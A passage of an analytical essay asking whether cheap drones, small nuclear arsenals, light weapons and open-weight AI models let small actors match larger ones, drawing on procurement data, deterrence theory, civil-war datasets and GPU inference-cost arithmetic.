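Fast change favours small makers when designs become obsolete before a factory can recover its fixed costs. Suppose a workshop makes a drone for $500. A factory spends $1 million on tooling, then makes 5,000 of the same drone a month for $400 each. If it sells them at $500, it recovers the tooling cost after 10,000 drones, or two months. If jamming makes the drone useless after six weeks, the factory loses $250,000. If the design lasts a year, the factory gains $5 million.

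However, few changes make the whole drone out of date. A new jammer may require a new radio, while the motors, frame and battery stay the same. So it makes sense to produce motors in a large factory and leave final assembly to small firms that can change the radio in an afternoon.

Ukraine's drone industry has been moving toward mass production. Motor-G, the country's largest maker of drone motors, needed a year and a half to start mass production, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Little by little away from China*. By August 2025 it was making close to 100,000 motors a month. At four motors per drone, that is enough for about one in fifteen of the FPV drones Ukraine made that year. Another firm in the same article was still working in a basement, winding optical fibre onto 3D-printed spools.

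Long-range drones suit large plants better, because they need engines, moulded bodies and navigation equipment. Russia makes most of its Gerans at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. Such a plant can spread the cost of its tooling over thousands of drones a month, but it is also an obvious target. UNIAN's *Россия прячет производство "Шахедов" под землей из-за ударов Украины* (2026), citing the Institute for the Study of War, reports that Russia is building underground workshops there to protect them from Ukrainian strikes. This adds a fixed cost that scattered workshops do not have, but it may be worth paying because a plant that survives can keep its unit costs low.

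### How each side buys its drones

Ukraine lets soldiers choose many of their own drones. Under its ePoints system, units submit video of their strikes and earn points for the ones officials confirm. They can spend the points on Brave1 Market, an online shop run by the government's defence technology group. Another state marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, lets units order with budget money and delivers in nine days on average, according to Censor.NET's *Defence Ministry contracts over UAH 333 billion worth of drones* (2026). A firm whose drones stop working soon loses customers, without the ministry having to find out why the drones failed.

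Such a system has drawbacks. Units that hit many targets can buy more drones and hit still more, while units with few drones or in quiet sectors may earn little. Splitting purchases into hundreds of small orders also gives Ukraine less bargaining power with suppliers, as the fibre shortage shows.

In March 2026 the ministry partly centralised drone buying. It now uses combat data from ePoints and other systems to rank drones by how well they work. The General Staff then decides which types and quantities to order, and one agency places the contracts. A new scheme, Baseline, guarantees frontline units a monthly supply of the most popular types, whatever their score.

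Russia, by contrast, began with state orders, large plants and central purchasing. Its best-known drone unit, Rubikon, answers to the defence ministry, tests equipment and methods, trains other units, and specializes in attacking Ukrainian drone crews and supply routes. Syrskyi says that Russia is copying Ukraine's technical, tactical and organizational solutions and expanding them. He has an interest in asking for more resources, but such copying would not be surprising, since France adopted Prussia's system of reserves after losing to Prussia. Ukraine's organizational lead would be worth less once Russia, the larger country, had copied it.

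### Two forecasts that doubted the drone revolution

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), published six years before the invasion, Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that drones would spread less easily than many people feared. Building a good one takes laboratories, testing and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries. Using it also takes organization and infrastructure, much as adoption-capacity theory would suggest. They examined reconnaissance drones, uncrewed combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to make or adopt them.

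Their summary in The Diplomat, *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* (2016), pointed out that a single large American drone needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground, and concluded that "the use of drone strikes will not proliferate". A second Diplomat article, *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), added that rifle fire and off-the-shelf software could stop many drones.

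The forecast about strikes was wrong. Gilli and Gilli had in mind drones expensive enough to need protecting, but Ukraine and Russia made drones so cheap that they could afford to lose most of them. If a $600 drone has a one-in-ten chance of destroying a tank, destroying one costs $6,000 on average, while a modern tank costs several million dollars. Countermeasures that would defeat a small fleet of Reapers only increase the number of FPVs an army needs.

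They were more accurate in saying that an army also needs skilled crews, communications and new organizations to use drones well. But Ukraine built much of this within a few years, with help from volunteers and civilian firms, which their theory gave little reason to expect.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested three popular claims about drones against the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh: that drones favour the attacker, that they help the weak catch up with the strong, and that they will end close combat. Calcara and colleagues rejected all three, arguing that air warfare is a contest between hiding and finding, and that drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming unless skilled people and expensive equipment support them. Their study covered drones weighing over 600 kilograms that fly at medium altitude for many hours, such as the Turkish TB2, so it is unfair to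 treat it as a forecast about FPVs.

They were mostly right about those large drones. Ukraine's TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion but became rare over the front once Russia had organized its air defences. In *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*, published that July, Calcara and colleagues already argued that the excitement about such drones ignored their vulnerability to air defences.

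Small FPV drones have mainly helped the defender, as Calcara and colleagues would have expected, because attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground. UNIAN describes a zone up to 30 kilometres wide along the front in which drones can detect any movement. Close combat continues, but Russian assault groups that once numbered dozens of men now often have only a few, and Ukrainian infantry often act as observers while drones do most of the killing. Small drones also helped the weaker side much more than Calcara and colleagues found that large drones could.

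### How far drones made up for size

The Ukrainian defence ministry says drones hit about 90 per cent of the Russian targets its forces strike (Hodunova, *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*, 2026). Even if that figure is too high, drones clearly took over much of the work of artillery, which had been one of Russia's main advantages. Tourret (2025) compares them to a permanent blast of grapeshot along the front and says they help armies keep fighting despite extreme losses of men and heavy equipment.

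Analysts disagree about how much drones change war in general. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the developments in Ukraine are a revolution in military affairs, meaning a lasting change in how armies create and use military power. Meduza thinks drones have not changed the basic pattern of the fighting and could prolong the stalemate for years. Both views could be right if the new way of fighting mostly produces stalemate. Fried doubts that drones will stay dominant, because defences against them are improving quickly.

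A stalemate is still a good result for the smaller side, and it counts against step (5), that power concentrates. Drones were only part of the reason, since Ukraine also had minefields, artillery, and Western missiles and intelligence, and Russia made serious mistakes early on. Ukraine also still needed a lot of money, even with cheap weapons. In the first half of 2026 its ministry signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that the industry could double its output that year if foreign funding allowed. OSW estimated in 2025 that a brigade needed about 2,500 FPVs a month but used several hundred.

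Much of the money comes from allies, so Ukraine has closed part of the gap by pooling resources, which premise (4) has to rule out as a way for smaller powers to catch up. According to CNA's *China's grip on drone components complicates Europe's defence self-reliance*, the European Union set up a €90 billion loan for Ukraine in 2026, with about €60 billion for defence. The loan was supposed to pay mainly for equipment from Ukraine, the EU and approved partners. But those countries could not make enough drone parts in time, so in April the European Commission let more than 35 per cent of a drone's value come from elsewhere. According to the Financial Times, this allowed Ukraine to buy certain parts from China, which also supplies Russia.

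## Weapons for which a small quantity is enough

Ukraine needs millions of drones a year because each one does very little damage to the Russian army as a whole. But a country may need only a few dozen nuclear warheads to deter an invasion, and a guerrilla band can close a road with one bomb. These last two cases are the strongest counterexamples to premise (3), because a larger actor that buys more of the same weapon gains little from the extra ones.

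### Two curves

How many weapons are enough, so that more would add little, depends on their purpose. Forty missiles may be plenty to threaten cities but far too few to destroy another country's missiles.

Suppose each of a country's missiles has one chance in ten of surviving an enemy attack, getting past the defences and hitting a city. If the missiles succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n missiles hits a city is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table compares this chance with the strength of the same number of battleships under Lanchester's square law.

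| Number of weapons | Chance that at least one missile gets through | Strength of a battle fleet (10 ships = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1 |
| 20 | 88% | 4 |
| 40 | 98.5% | 16 |
| 80 | 99.98% | 64 |

The fleet's strength quadruples each time it doubles in size, whereas each extra missile adds less than the one before. Going from 10 to 20 missiles raises the chance that at least one gets through by 23 percentage points, and going from 40 to 80 raises it by only 1.5. A fleet of 20 ships is strong against 10 ships and weak against 40, but 20 missiles threaten a city equally well whether the enemy has 10 missiles or 1,000, unless the enemy can use its larger force to reduce each missile's one-in-ten chance of getting through.

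### Waltz on small nuclear arsenals

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz distinguished defence, which is the ability to stop an attack, from deterrence, which is the threat to punish one. With ordinary weapons, a country usually had to beat the enemy's army before it could do great harm to the enemy's cities. A nuclear missile can destroy a city while the enemy's army is still undefeated. Waltz concluded that states must compare forces meant for fighting, but that a force meant for deterrence only has to be able to do unacceptable damage, and adding weapons beyond that point does not make it better.

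He contrasted missiles with the battleships that the Dreadnought made obsolete. Missiles do not fight each other, so an old one that can still reach a city keeps its value as long as it survives.

In the 1960s the American defence secretary Robert McNamara thought deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to destroy at least a fifth of its population and half of its industry. Waltz called such estimates absurdly high. He thought a small state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let others believe it had more. To disarm it, an attacker would have to know where every warhead was and be sure none would move or fire first. When American commanders considered bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the air force promised to destroy 90 per cent of them but would not guarantee the rest.

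*The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals* (2016) gives similar arithmetic for a larger force. A state with 100 weapons that lost half of them in a surprise attack could still strike back with the other 50. One 300-kiloton bomb over London on a workday would immediately kill about 240,000 people.

The political scientist Scott Sagan objected that every new nuclear state adds to the risk of an accident or a miscalculation. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. Sagan's objection is a strong reason to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, but it does not contradict Waltz's claim that a small arsenal can deter a large one.

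### When size and accuracy matter again

A small nuclear arsenal deters only if some of it would survive an attack. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that states are losing their ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. (Counterforce means attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities.) *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on their article, attributes this mainly to more accurate weapons and better remote sensing.

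Suppose a small state keeps 40 missiles in silos at known locations, and a large state fires three warheads at each silo. If each warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its silo, five missiles survive on average, and the attacker has almost no chance of destroying them all. If better guidance raises each warhead's chance to 80 per cent, there is a 73 per cent chance that no missile survives. With six of these warheads for each silo, that rises to 99.7 per cent. The attacker now benefits from having more warheads as well as more accurate ones, so 40 missiles are no longer enough for the small state.

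Waltz would answer that even a 73 per cent chance of success leaves a 27 per cent chance of losing a city, and that no sane government would take that risk. The example also understates the attacker's difficulty, because missiles on trucks and submarines move, and a government that detects an attack might fire before the warheads land. No country has tried to disarm a nuclear-armed enemy, so the argument rests on models of weapons and guesses about what leaders would risk.

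Some states do behave as if the number of warheads matters. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press estimated that China was on track to double its deliverable warheads from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and the American defence department expected at least 1,500 by 2035. China may want enough warheads to survive an American attack, or it may have other reasons, such as prestige or a possible war over Taiwan. If survival is the reason, there is still a number that is enough, but American technology has raised it, and a poorer country might not be able to keep up.

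### The cost of the first bomb

Waltz described deterrent forces as quite cheap to build and maintain, but he accepted that a weapons programme takes many years, a lot of money, and skilled administrators and technicians. The United States spent about $2 billion on its first atomic bombs, mostly on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

Most of this is a fixed cost. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and each warhead then costs $20 million. A state that wants 50 warheads pays $220 million for each, while one that wants 1,000 pays $30 million. The large state gets the same kind of discount as the king with the foundry, but if 50 warheads are enough to deter an attack, the discount doesn't make it any better at deterring one.

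The fixed cost of nuclear weapons still keeps many countries from acquiring them, as do export controls and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only nine states are thought to have them today. Nuclear weapons are good evidence that a state with a small arsenal can match one with a large arsenal, but they do not satisfy premise (1), that the technology becomes available to many actors.

### Light weapons and civil wars

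Assault rifles and homemade bombs are much easier to get. Suppose a government has to guard 100 bridges with 50 soldiers at each. It needs 5,000 soldiers, yet 150 rebels can outnumber the guards three to one at any bridge they choose. Portable anti-aircraft missiles have a similar effect. The United States began supplying Stinger missiles to Afghan rebels in 1986, and Soviet pilots had to take precautions even on flights where there were no missiles nearby. Historians disagree about how much the missiles contributed to the Soviet withdrawal.

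If cheap weapons were all that rebels needed, guerrilla war should have become more common as these weapons spread. *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (Kalyvas and Balcells, 2010) sorts 147 civil wars by the weapons each side used in the first year. In an irregular, or guerrilla, war, the government has tanks and artillery while the rebels have only light weapons. In a conventional civil war both sides have heavy weapons, and in what Kalyvas and Balcells call a symmetric non-conventional war neither does.

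| Type of civil war | Began 1944–90 | Began 1991–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 67 (66%) | 12 (26%) |
| Conventional | 28 (28%) | 22 (48%) |
| Symmetric non-conventional | 6 (6%) | 12 (26%) |

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and its allies gave rebels weapons, training and money. Kalyvas and Balcells think revolutionary beliefs and military doctrine mattered too. Mao Zedong and others taught rebels to build a disciplined party that could govern the areas it held. The United States gave governments comparable help, but Kalyvas and Balcells argue that rebels gained more, because outside support allowed groups that could otherwise barely have fought to sustain a guerrilla war.

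After 1991 large foreign powers stopped supporting guerrillas. Some guerrilla wars then ended, including those in El Salvador and Mozambique, even though cheap weapons from the former Soviet republics were spreading. Wars in Peru, Colombia and Cambodia continued for a time, but the rebels there relied mainly on local resources. Besides rifles, guerrillas therefore seem to need things such as training, organization and a political cause, which a large foreign power often supplied.

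The number of new irregular wars fell less sharply than their share, from about 1.4 a year to 0.9. Part of the fall in share came from a rise in conventional wars, many of them in the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, where rival groups inherited parts of an army. The later period covers only 14 years and 12 irregular wars.

The evidence on ideology is mixed. After controlling for terrain, income and ethnic conflict, Kalyvas and Balcells estimate that a civil war with Marxist rebels had an 84 per cent chance of being irregular, against 46 per cent for other civil wars. But Marxist rebels took part in only 33 of the Cold War's civil wars, so at least half of the 67 irregular wars must have been irregular for other reasons.

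### Why states stopped winning

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers won 81 per cent of those they fought before the First World War and 40 per cent of those they fought after it. For other states, the figure fell from 80 to 33 per cent.

The wars that states didn't win include draws as well as losses. Lyall and Wilson count a war as a win for the state only if the state makes no political concessions or destroys the rebel organization. If the rebels get some of what they wanted, they count it as a draw. Colombia's war with the M-19 group counts as a draw because M-19 gave up its weapons and became a legal political party.

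Lyall and Wilson blame mechanization. Soldiers who lived off the land had to deal with local people and got to know them, but soldiers who travel in vehicles and get their supplies from distant bases know less about the population. They find it harder to tell rebels from civilians, and when they punish the wrong people they may create more rebels. Lyall and Wilson found that states with more mechanized armies were more likely to lose, as were foreign occupiers and states whose opponents had outside support. They found no clear effect from rough terrain, which is a popular explanation.

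If they are right, a large state's extra machines can hurt its chances against guerrillas. But mechanization spread during the same decades as nationalism and the collapse of colonial empires, so their effects are hard to separate. Win rates also fell slightly more for the smaller powers, whose armies were usually less mechanized. Van Wie, who with Jacob Walden studied American and British units in Iraq, argues that researchers should consider an army's equipment together with how it uses its forces, much as Biddle does for conventional war.

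The historical record is also incomplete. Lyall and Wilson found only 105 insurgencies from before 1900 and say they must have missed some, especially where a state wiped out the rebels and their society. Adding those cases would make the fall in state victories look larger. But nearly half of all their cases appear in none of the four main datasets they drew on, so the result depends heavily on their own research.

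Lyall and Wilson's figures seem to conflict with a preliminary finding by Kalyvas and Balcells that governments are more likely to win irregular civil wars than other kinds. But Lyall and Wilson compare guerrilla wars across two centuries, while Kalyvas and Balcells compare different kinds of civil war since 1944. Both findings can be true if guerrillas do better than they used to but still worse than rebels with tanks.

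### Harm, denial and rule

How much force an actor needs depends on whether it wants to inflict harm, deny control or rule territory. Inflicting harm takes the least, since one bomb in a market can do it. To deny control, an actor has to stop its opponent from governing or safely using an area, so it must attack often enough that the opponent can never relax. To rule, it must collect taxes, settle disputes and keep rivals out, every day and almost everywhere.

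Guerrillas have often managed the first two. They can rule remote areas, but taking over a whole country usually requires more than light weapons. Mao planned to wear the government down and then defeat it with a conventional army, as the Chinese Communists did in 1949. North Vietnam likewise took Saigon in 1975 with tanks and artillery. According to Kalyvas and Balcells, irregular wars more often turn into wars of attrition. A later study, *Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas 2014), found that irregular wars last significantly longer than other civil wars, as we would expect if rebels are strong enough to deny the government control but too weak to take it themselves.

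Foreign occupiers are the main exception, because they can go home. Britain left Aden in 1967 after a guerrilla campaign. The rebels only had to deny Britain control, not defeat its army, to take over the country, though they still had to govern it afterwards.

Small nuclear arsenals have similar limits. Waltz thought they were poor tools for blackmail, since few would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a minor demand. He also doubted that Israel's weapons could protect disputed land. Nuclear weapons can make conquest too dangerous for an enemy, but they are no use for policing a city. Britain and France had nuclear weapons and still depended on the United States for much of their security.

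### A test for new technologies

Whether a small holder of a new technology can match a large one depends partly on whether its goal needs one success or many, and whether the opponent can cancel a success by spending more.

A country with a small nuclear arsenal may need only one successful strike, which an opponent can prevent only by finding and destroying nearly every warhead. Guerrillas who want to keep a road closed need repeated successes, but extra patrols may not stop them. An AI model might favour small users if it has to find only one flaw in a rival's software, unless the rival can run more copies and fix the flaw first. A few dreadnoughts were not enough, because controlling the sea took a whole fleet and a richer navy could always build more ships.

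## What stays scarce when an AI model is free: computing power

An open-weight model is easier to get than any of the weapons described so far. Once a developer publishes one, a copy costs almost nothing, so premise (1) holds about as well as it can. But the computers that run the model are still expensive, and a few companies own most of them.

### The case that open models spread power

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter signed by companies in July 2026, argues that free models let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without paying to train it. More companies can then adapt and host models, and competition between them lowers prices. A customer that holds the weights can also change supplier without losing what it has built. On security, the letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that, when many users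 rely on a few closed models, a failure in one can disrupt everything that depends on it.

Google and OpenAI signed although they mostly sell closed models, while Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Several signatories stand to earn more if more people have a free model to run, since Nvidia and AMD make AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent them out. That doesn't make their arguments wrong. But the signatories also ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, which would hardly be necessary if free models were enough.

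Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that open weights could make "the difference between being free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". A yeoman was a small farmer who owned his land. A company that sells access to a closed model can change what it lets customers do, whereas a downloaded model belongs to the user. The comparison fits best if the user also owns the computer that runs it. Someone who runs a free model on rented chips is closer to a tenant farmer, because they can switch providers but still depend on one.

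Alexander was among the critics who objected in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to be open. He recalls that they did not yet know how much AI would depend on computing power, and that they feared anyone with the model could become a leading laboratory. People who download a model today can use it and retrain it for new purposes, but they lack the computing power to develop the next one.

Konwinski worries that a handful of companies will decide who may work on the most advanced AI. His example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen the answers given to users who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that the company thought it had the right to make that decision. He points to the early internet, which stayed open because people chose to keep its protocols free for anyone to use. He doesn't think openness is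 enough for AI, so he also wants a research commons with public and charitable money and computing power on the scale of the leading laboratories, though he expects it to have less money than the largest of them.

### What it takes to run a large model

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) prices the hardware for Kimi-K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. At 8 bits (one byte) each, the parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). One common GPU, Nvidia's A100, holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone need 13 of them. The paper allows 16, which leaves some memory for users' text. At $15,000 each, the 16 GPUs cost $240,000, not counting the servers that house them, the building or the staff.

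Mistral Large 4, with about 1.05 trillion parameters, would fit on the same 16 chips. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would need 35 chips, costing $525,000, just to hold its weights.

Few households or small firms could pay this, but any government could. The 16 chips cost about 6 per cent as much as one Patriot missile, so the fixed cost of running a single copy of a large model is much lower than that of a shipyard or a nuclear programme.

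Smaller models are cheaper still. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, runs on a single $2,000 graphics card. In the scores that Pan and colleagues collected, it did slightly better than Kimi-K2 in mathematics and much better in coding, but worse in science and general knowledge. Tests like these mostly use short problems with known answers, so Qwen3-30B may compare less well with Kimi-K2 on long or unfamiliar work.

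### Why a busy machine is cheaper

A model writes one token (a fragment of a word) at a time. For each token, the GPU has to bring the parameters from its memory to the circuits that do the calculations. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from a simple model in which the time per token is the longer of two times:

Reading time = bytes of parameters / bytes the GPU reads per second

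Calculating time = 2 × parameters × requests in progress / operations the GPU does per second

An Nvidia H100 GPU can read 3.3 trillion bytes and do 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If it runs a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, reading the parameters takes 21 milliseconds, but the calculations for one request take only 0.07 milliseconds. With a single user, the calculating circuits are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

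During this idle time, the GPU can use the parameters it has already loaded to answer other requests, which is called batching. The table shows how much money batching saves if the GPU costs $2 an hour.

| Requests in progress | Time per token | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 milliseconds | $11.78 |
| 10 | 21 milliseconds | $1.18 |
| 100 | 21 milliseconds | $0.12 |
| 300 | 21 milliseconds | $0.04 |
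| 600 | 42 milliseconds | $0.04 |

Up to about 300 simultaneous requests, each extra one adds almost nothing to the cost. Beyond that, the calculations take longer than reading the model from memory, so more requests slow everyone down without making tokens cheaper, and the operator does better to add another GPU. Real costs are higher because each request needs its own memory and running a large model requires sending data between GPUs. In Erdil's full cost model, which includes both factors, running a 70-billion-parameter AI model costs about $0.27 per million tokens, with seven GPUs and 136 requests at a time.

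Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how much underusing a machine raises the cost per token. Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small model, cost $15.25 per million tokens on two H100s at one request a second, and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. For another model, the cost at low use was 36 times the cost at high use. One request a second is 86,400 a day, more than a small office would send, so an office with its own machine would pay even more per token.

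Patil criticizes Pan and colleagues for assuming that the owner keeps the hardware fully busy during working hours. On that assumption, the hardware for Kimi-K2 pays for itself in 8.7 months if it replaces Claude 4 Opus, the most expensive commercial model in Pan's study, and in 69 months if it replaces GPT-5. An owner who used only a tenth of the capacity would need more than fifty years to break even against GPT-5.

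### How DeepSeek serves its models

The largest open models need even more requests to run cheaply. Many of them divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few for each token. The V3 and R1 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek have 256 experts in each layer and use eight per token, so each expert processes one token in 32 on average. Keeping every expert as busy as the GPU in the table would take 32 times as many requests, or nearly 10,000. DeepSeek explains, in a text reposted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, that a model using so few of its experts at a time needs an extremely large batch. The company spreads the experts over many GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts chosen for it.

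DeepSeek published its costs for one day in February 2025. Assuming $2 an hour for each GPU, it spent $87,072, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. That is equivalent to about 1,800 GPUs running all day. DeepSeek reported producing 168 billion tokens, at a cost of about 52 cents per million. At R1's prices, it would have earned $562,027, more than six times the cost. It actually earned less because V3 was cheaper, the website and app were free, and it offered a discount at night.

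Erdil's model puts the cost of running V3 at $1.10 per million tokens, about twice DeepSeek's figure. But it assumes each user gets 116 tokens a second, and DeepSeek's users got 20 to 22. Slower service allows larger batches, which lower the cost per token, so the two figures are roughly consistent.

A competitor may not need 1,800 GPUs to get similar costs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that outside engineers matched DeepSeek's system using free software on 96 H100s. At $2 per GPU per hour, 96 GPUs cost $192 an hour. Adding servers to such a system raises each server's output, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, but the LMSYS result suggests that a medium-sized company can get much of the benefit.

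Running a new model well also takes engineers. DeepSeek's V4 ran badly on AMD's chips when it was released, and AMD's team made it more than 100 times faster within 26 days (SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*). Anyone without such a team had to wait, but once the improvements are in free software, everyone who owns the same chips can use them.

Batching therefore gives busy operators an advantage, but not quite the one premise (3) requires. A small customer can send its requests to a company that hosts the model and batches them with other customers' requests, and pay nearly the same price per token as a large customer. The disadvantage falls on those who can't share, such as an army that refuses to send its plans through someone else's machines. It has to buy its own, and a large army can keep them busy more easily than a small one.

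### The access effect and the performance effect

Training and running models both become cheaper over time. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of such savings. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), which seems to favour small users, and those who spend as much as before get a better model (the performance effect).

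Imagine that a laboratory can buy 100 units of computing power for training, a company 10 and a group of hobbyists one. Some ability, such as finding flaws in software, initially takes 1,000 units to train. Each round of efficiency gains makes a unit ten times as effective. The laboratory gets the ability after one round, the company after two and the hobbyists after three. By then the laboratory's budget is worth 100,000 of the original units, and it may have found other abilities that the hobbyists do not know about.

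Pilz and colleagues describe an important exception, which arises if better performance stops being useful beyond some point. The leaders reach that point and everyone else catches up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a richer laboratory gains little by doing better. In a direct contest, however, a slight lead can be worth a lot. Their example is financial trading, where the fastest trader takes the profit even if the others are nearly as fast.

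The paper makes this argument about training, and notes that publishing the weights lets other people skip that cost. But a similar argument applies to running a published model. If it becomes ten times cheaper to run, a student who could afford one copy can run ten, and a company that could afford 100,000 can run a million. The student has gained something useful, but the company still has 100,000 times as many copies. How much this gap matters depends on how much power the extra copies add.

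### Who owns the computing power

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by the research organization Epoch AI. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into an equivalent number of H100 chips. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the total, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, also from Epoch AI.

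OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. Google's AI laboratory can't use all the computing power Google owns, because the company rents out much of it or uses it for other purposes (Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*). OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025 (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*). Even so, the leading laboratories did not yet use most of the world's AI chips (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). A company that wants to run an open model can therefore still find chips that the laboratories aren't using.

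Computing power is more concentrated by country than by company. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China about 15 per cent. On those figures, the chance that two random units of this computing power are in the same country is at least 58 per cent. The chance that two random points in Europe lay in the same state peaked at about 37 per cent. However, the estimate is based on where the clusters are located, and a foreign company may own or rent them.

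Gomes also summarizes a 2024 census by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of public cloud regions, which are places where a company rents out computers to anyone. They found such regions in only 39 countries, of which only 30 had regions with GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide countries into a "Compute North" with chips good enough for training, a "Compute South" with chips for running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither.

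Open weights probably help the Compute South most. Countries there can't train a leading model, but they can run one trained by someone else, and Gomes argues that this is one of the main ways for them to gain any AI capacity of their own. People in the Compute Desert still have to run a free model on their own hardware or in a data centre abroad.

### How far behind the free models are

If the best free models were years out of date, it would matter less who could run them. Alexander estimates that they are about six months behind the best closed models, and says this has held for several years. But *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open models have caught up, and *Open Weights, Many Winners*, from the investors' newsletter Aspiring for Intelligence, reports that some have moved ahead.

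The measured gap between open and closed models depends partly on the test. In 2025 scores from Pan and colleagues, Kimi-K2 trailed GPT-5 by only 2.3 points on a mathematics test, but GPT-5 scored 99.4 per cent, too close to full marks for the test to show how much better it was. The gap was 11.2 points on a coding test where neither model was close to full marks. Evidence that open models have caught up needs to come from tests where the best closed models still make many mistakes.

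A six-month lag makes little difference to a hospital that wants to summarize its records, but it could make a great difference to a country whose software has flaws that a rival's newer model can find. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. A laboratory growing that fast would have about twice as much computing power six months later, when a free model matches its old one.

The supply of free models also depends on a few developers with enough computing power to train them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese models made up 17 per cent of downloads of models less than a year old, and American models made up 16 per cent. Individuals and online communities accounted for most of the rest, but many of them had compressed or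 adapted models trained by large companies. If those companies stopped publishing models, people could keep the ones they had already downloaded but would fall further behind each year.

### Renting, pooling and home hardware

Premise (4) holds only if small users can't make up for owning few machines. The easiest way to try is to rent more. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model, and renting them costs $32 an hour at the $2 an hour each that Erdil assumes. A company that needs the model for a four-hour afternoon can rent them for $128, much as a city could hire a regiment for one summer.

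It may pay more than that in practice. Patil used a list price of $6.98 an hour for each H100, or $112 an hour for sixteen. He notes that customers who reserve machines in advance, or accept interruptions by the provider, pay between 30 and 70 per cent of the list price. A large organization with steady work can commit to a long period more easily than a small one that needs machines at short notice, and to that extent it gets computing power more cheaply.

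Rented machines can also run out. According to Aspiring for Intelligence, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers for Kimi K3 within 48 hours of its launch because it did not have enough GPUs. Anyone could still download the weights, but this did not increase the supply of chips. In a war or a financial crisis, many customers would want extra computing power at once, and providers would probably serve the largest or best connected first.

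Several small states could cut their costs by buying machines together. Suppose four states each have 75 requests in progress at a time. If each runs the 70-billion-parameter model on its own H100, it pays about 16 cents per million tokens in Erdil's simple cost model. If they share one H100, it handles all 300 requests and they pay 4 cents. Unlike cities behind a shared fortress, the states can shut out a member that doesn't pay, but they still have to agree on where to put the machines, who sees the data, and whose requests go first in an emergency.

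Pooling helps countries more with the price of computing power than with the amount they have. Epoch AI estimates that all countries other than the United States and China together have about 10 per cent of cluster performance. Even if they shared all of it, the United States would have seven or eight times as much.

Home hardware is the hardest to take away. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models, which store each parameter in fewer bits, on ordinary computers. Using 4 bits instead of 8 shrinks a model with 30 billion parameters from 30 gigabytes to 15, usually with some loss of quality. Gomes cites the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026 with versions for local use, as a sign that people no longer need powerful hardware to get useful results from open models.

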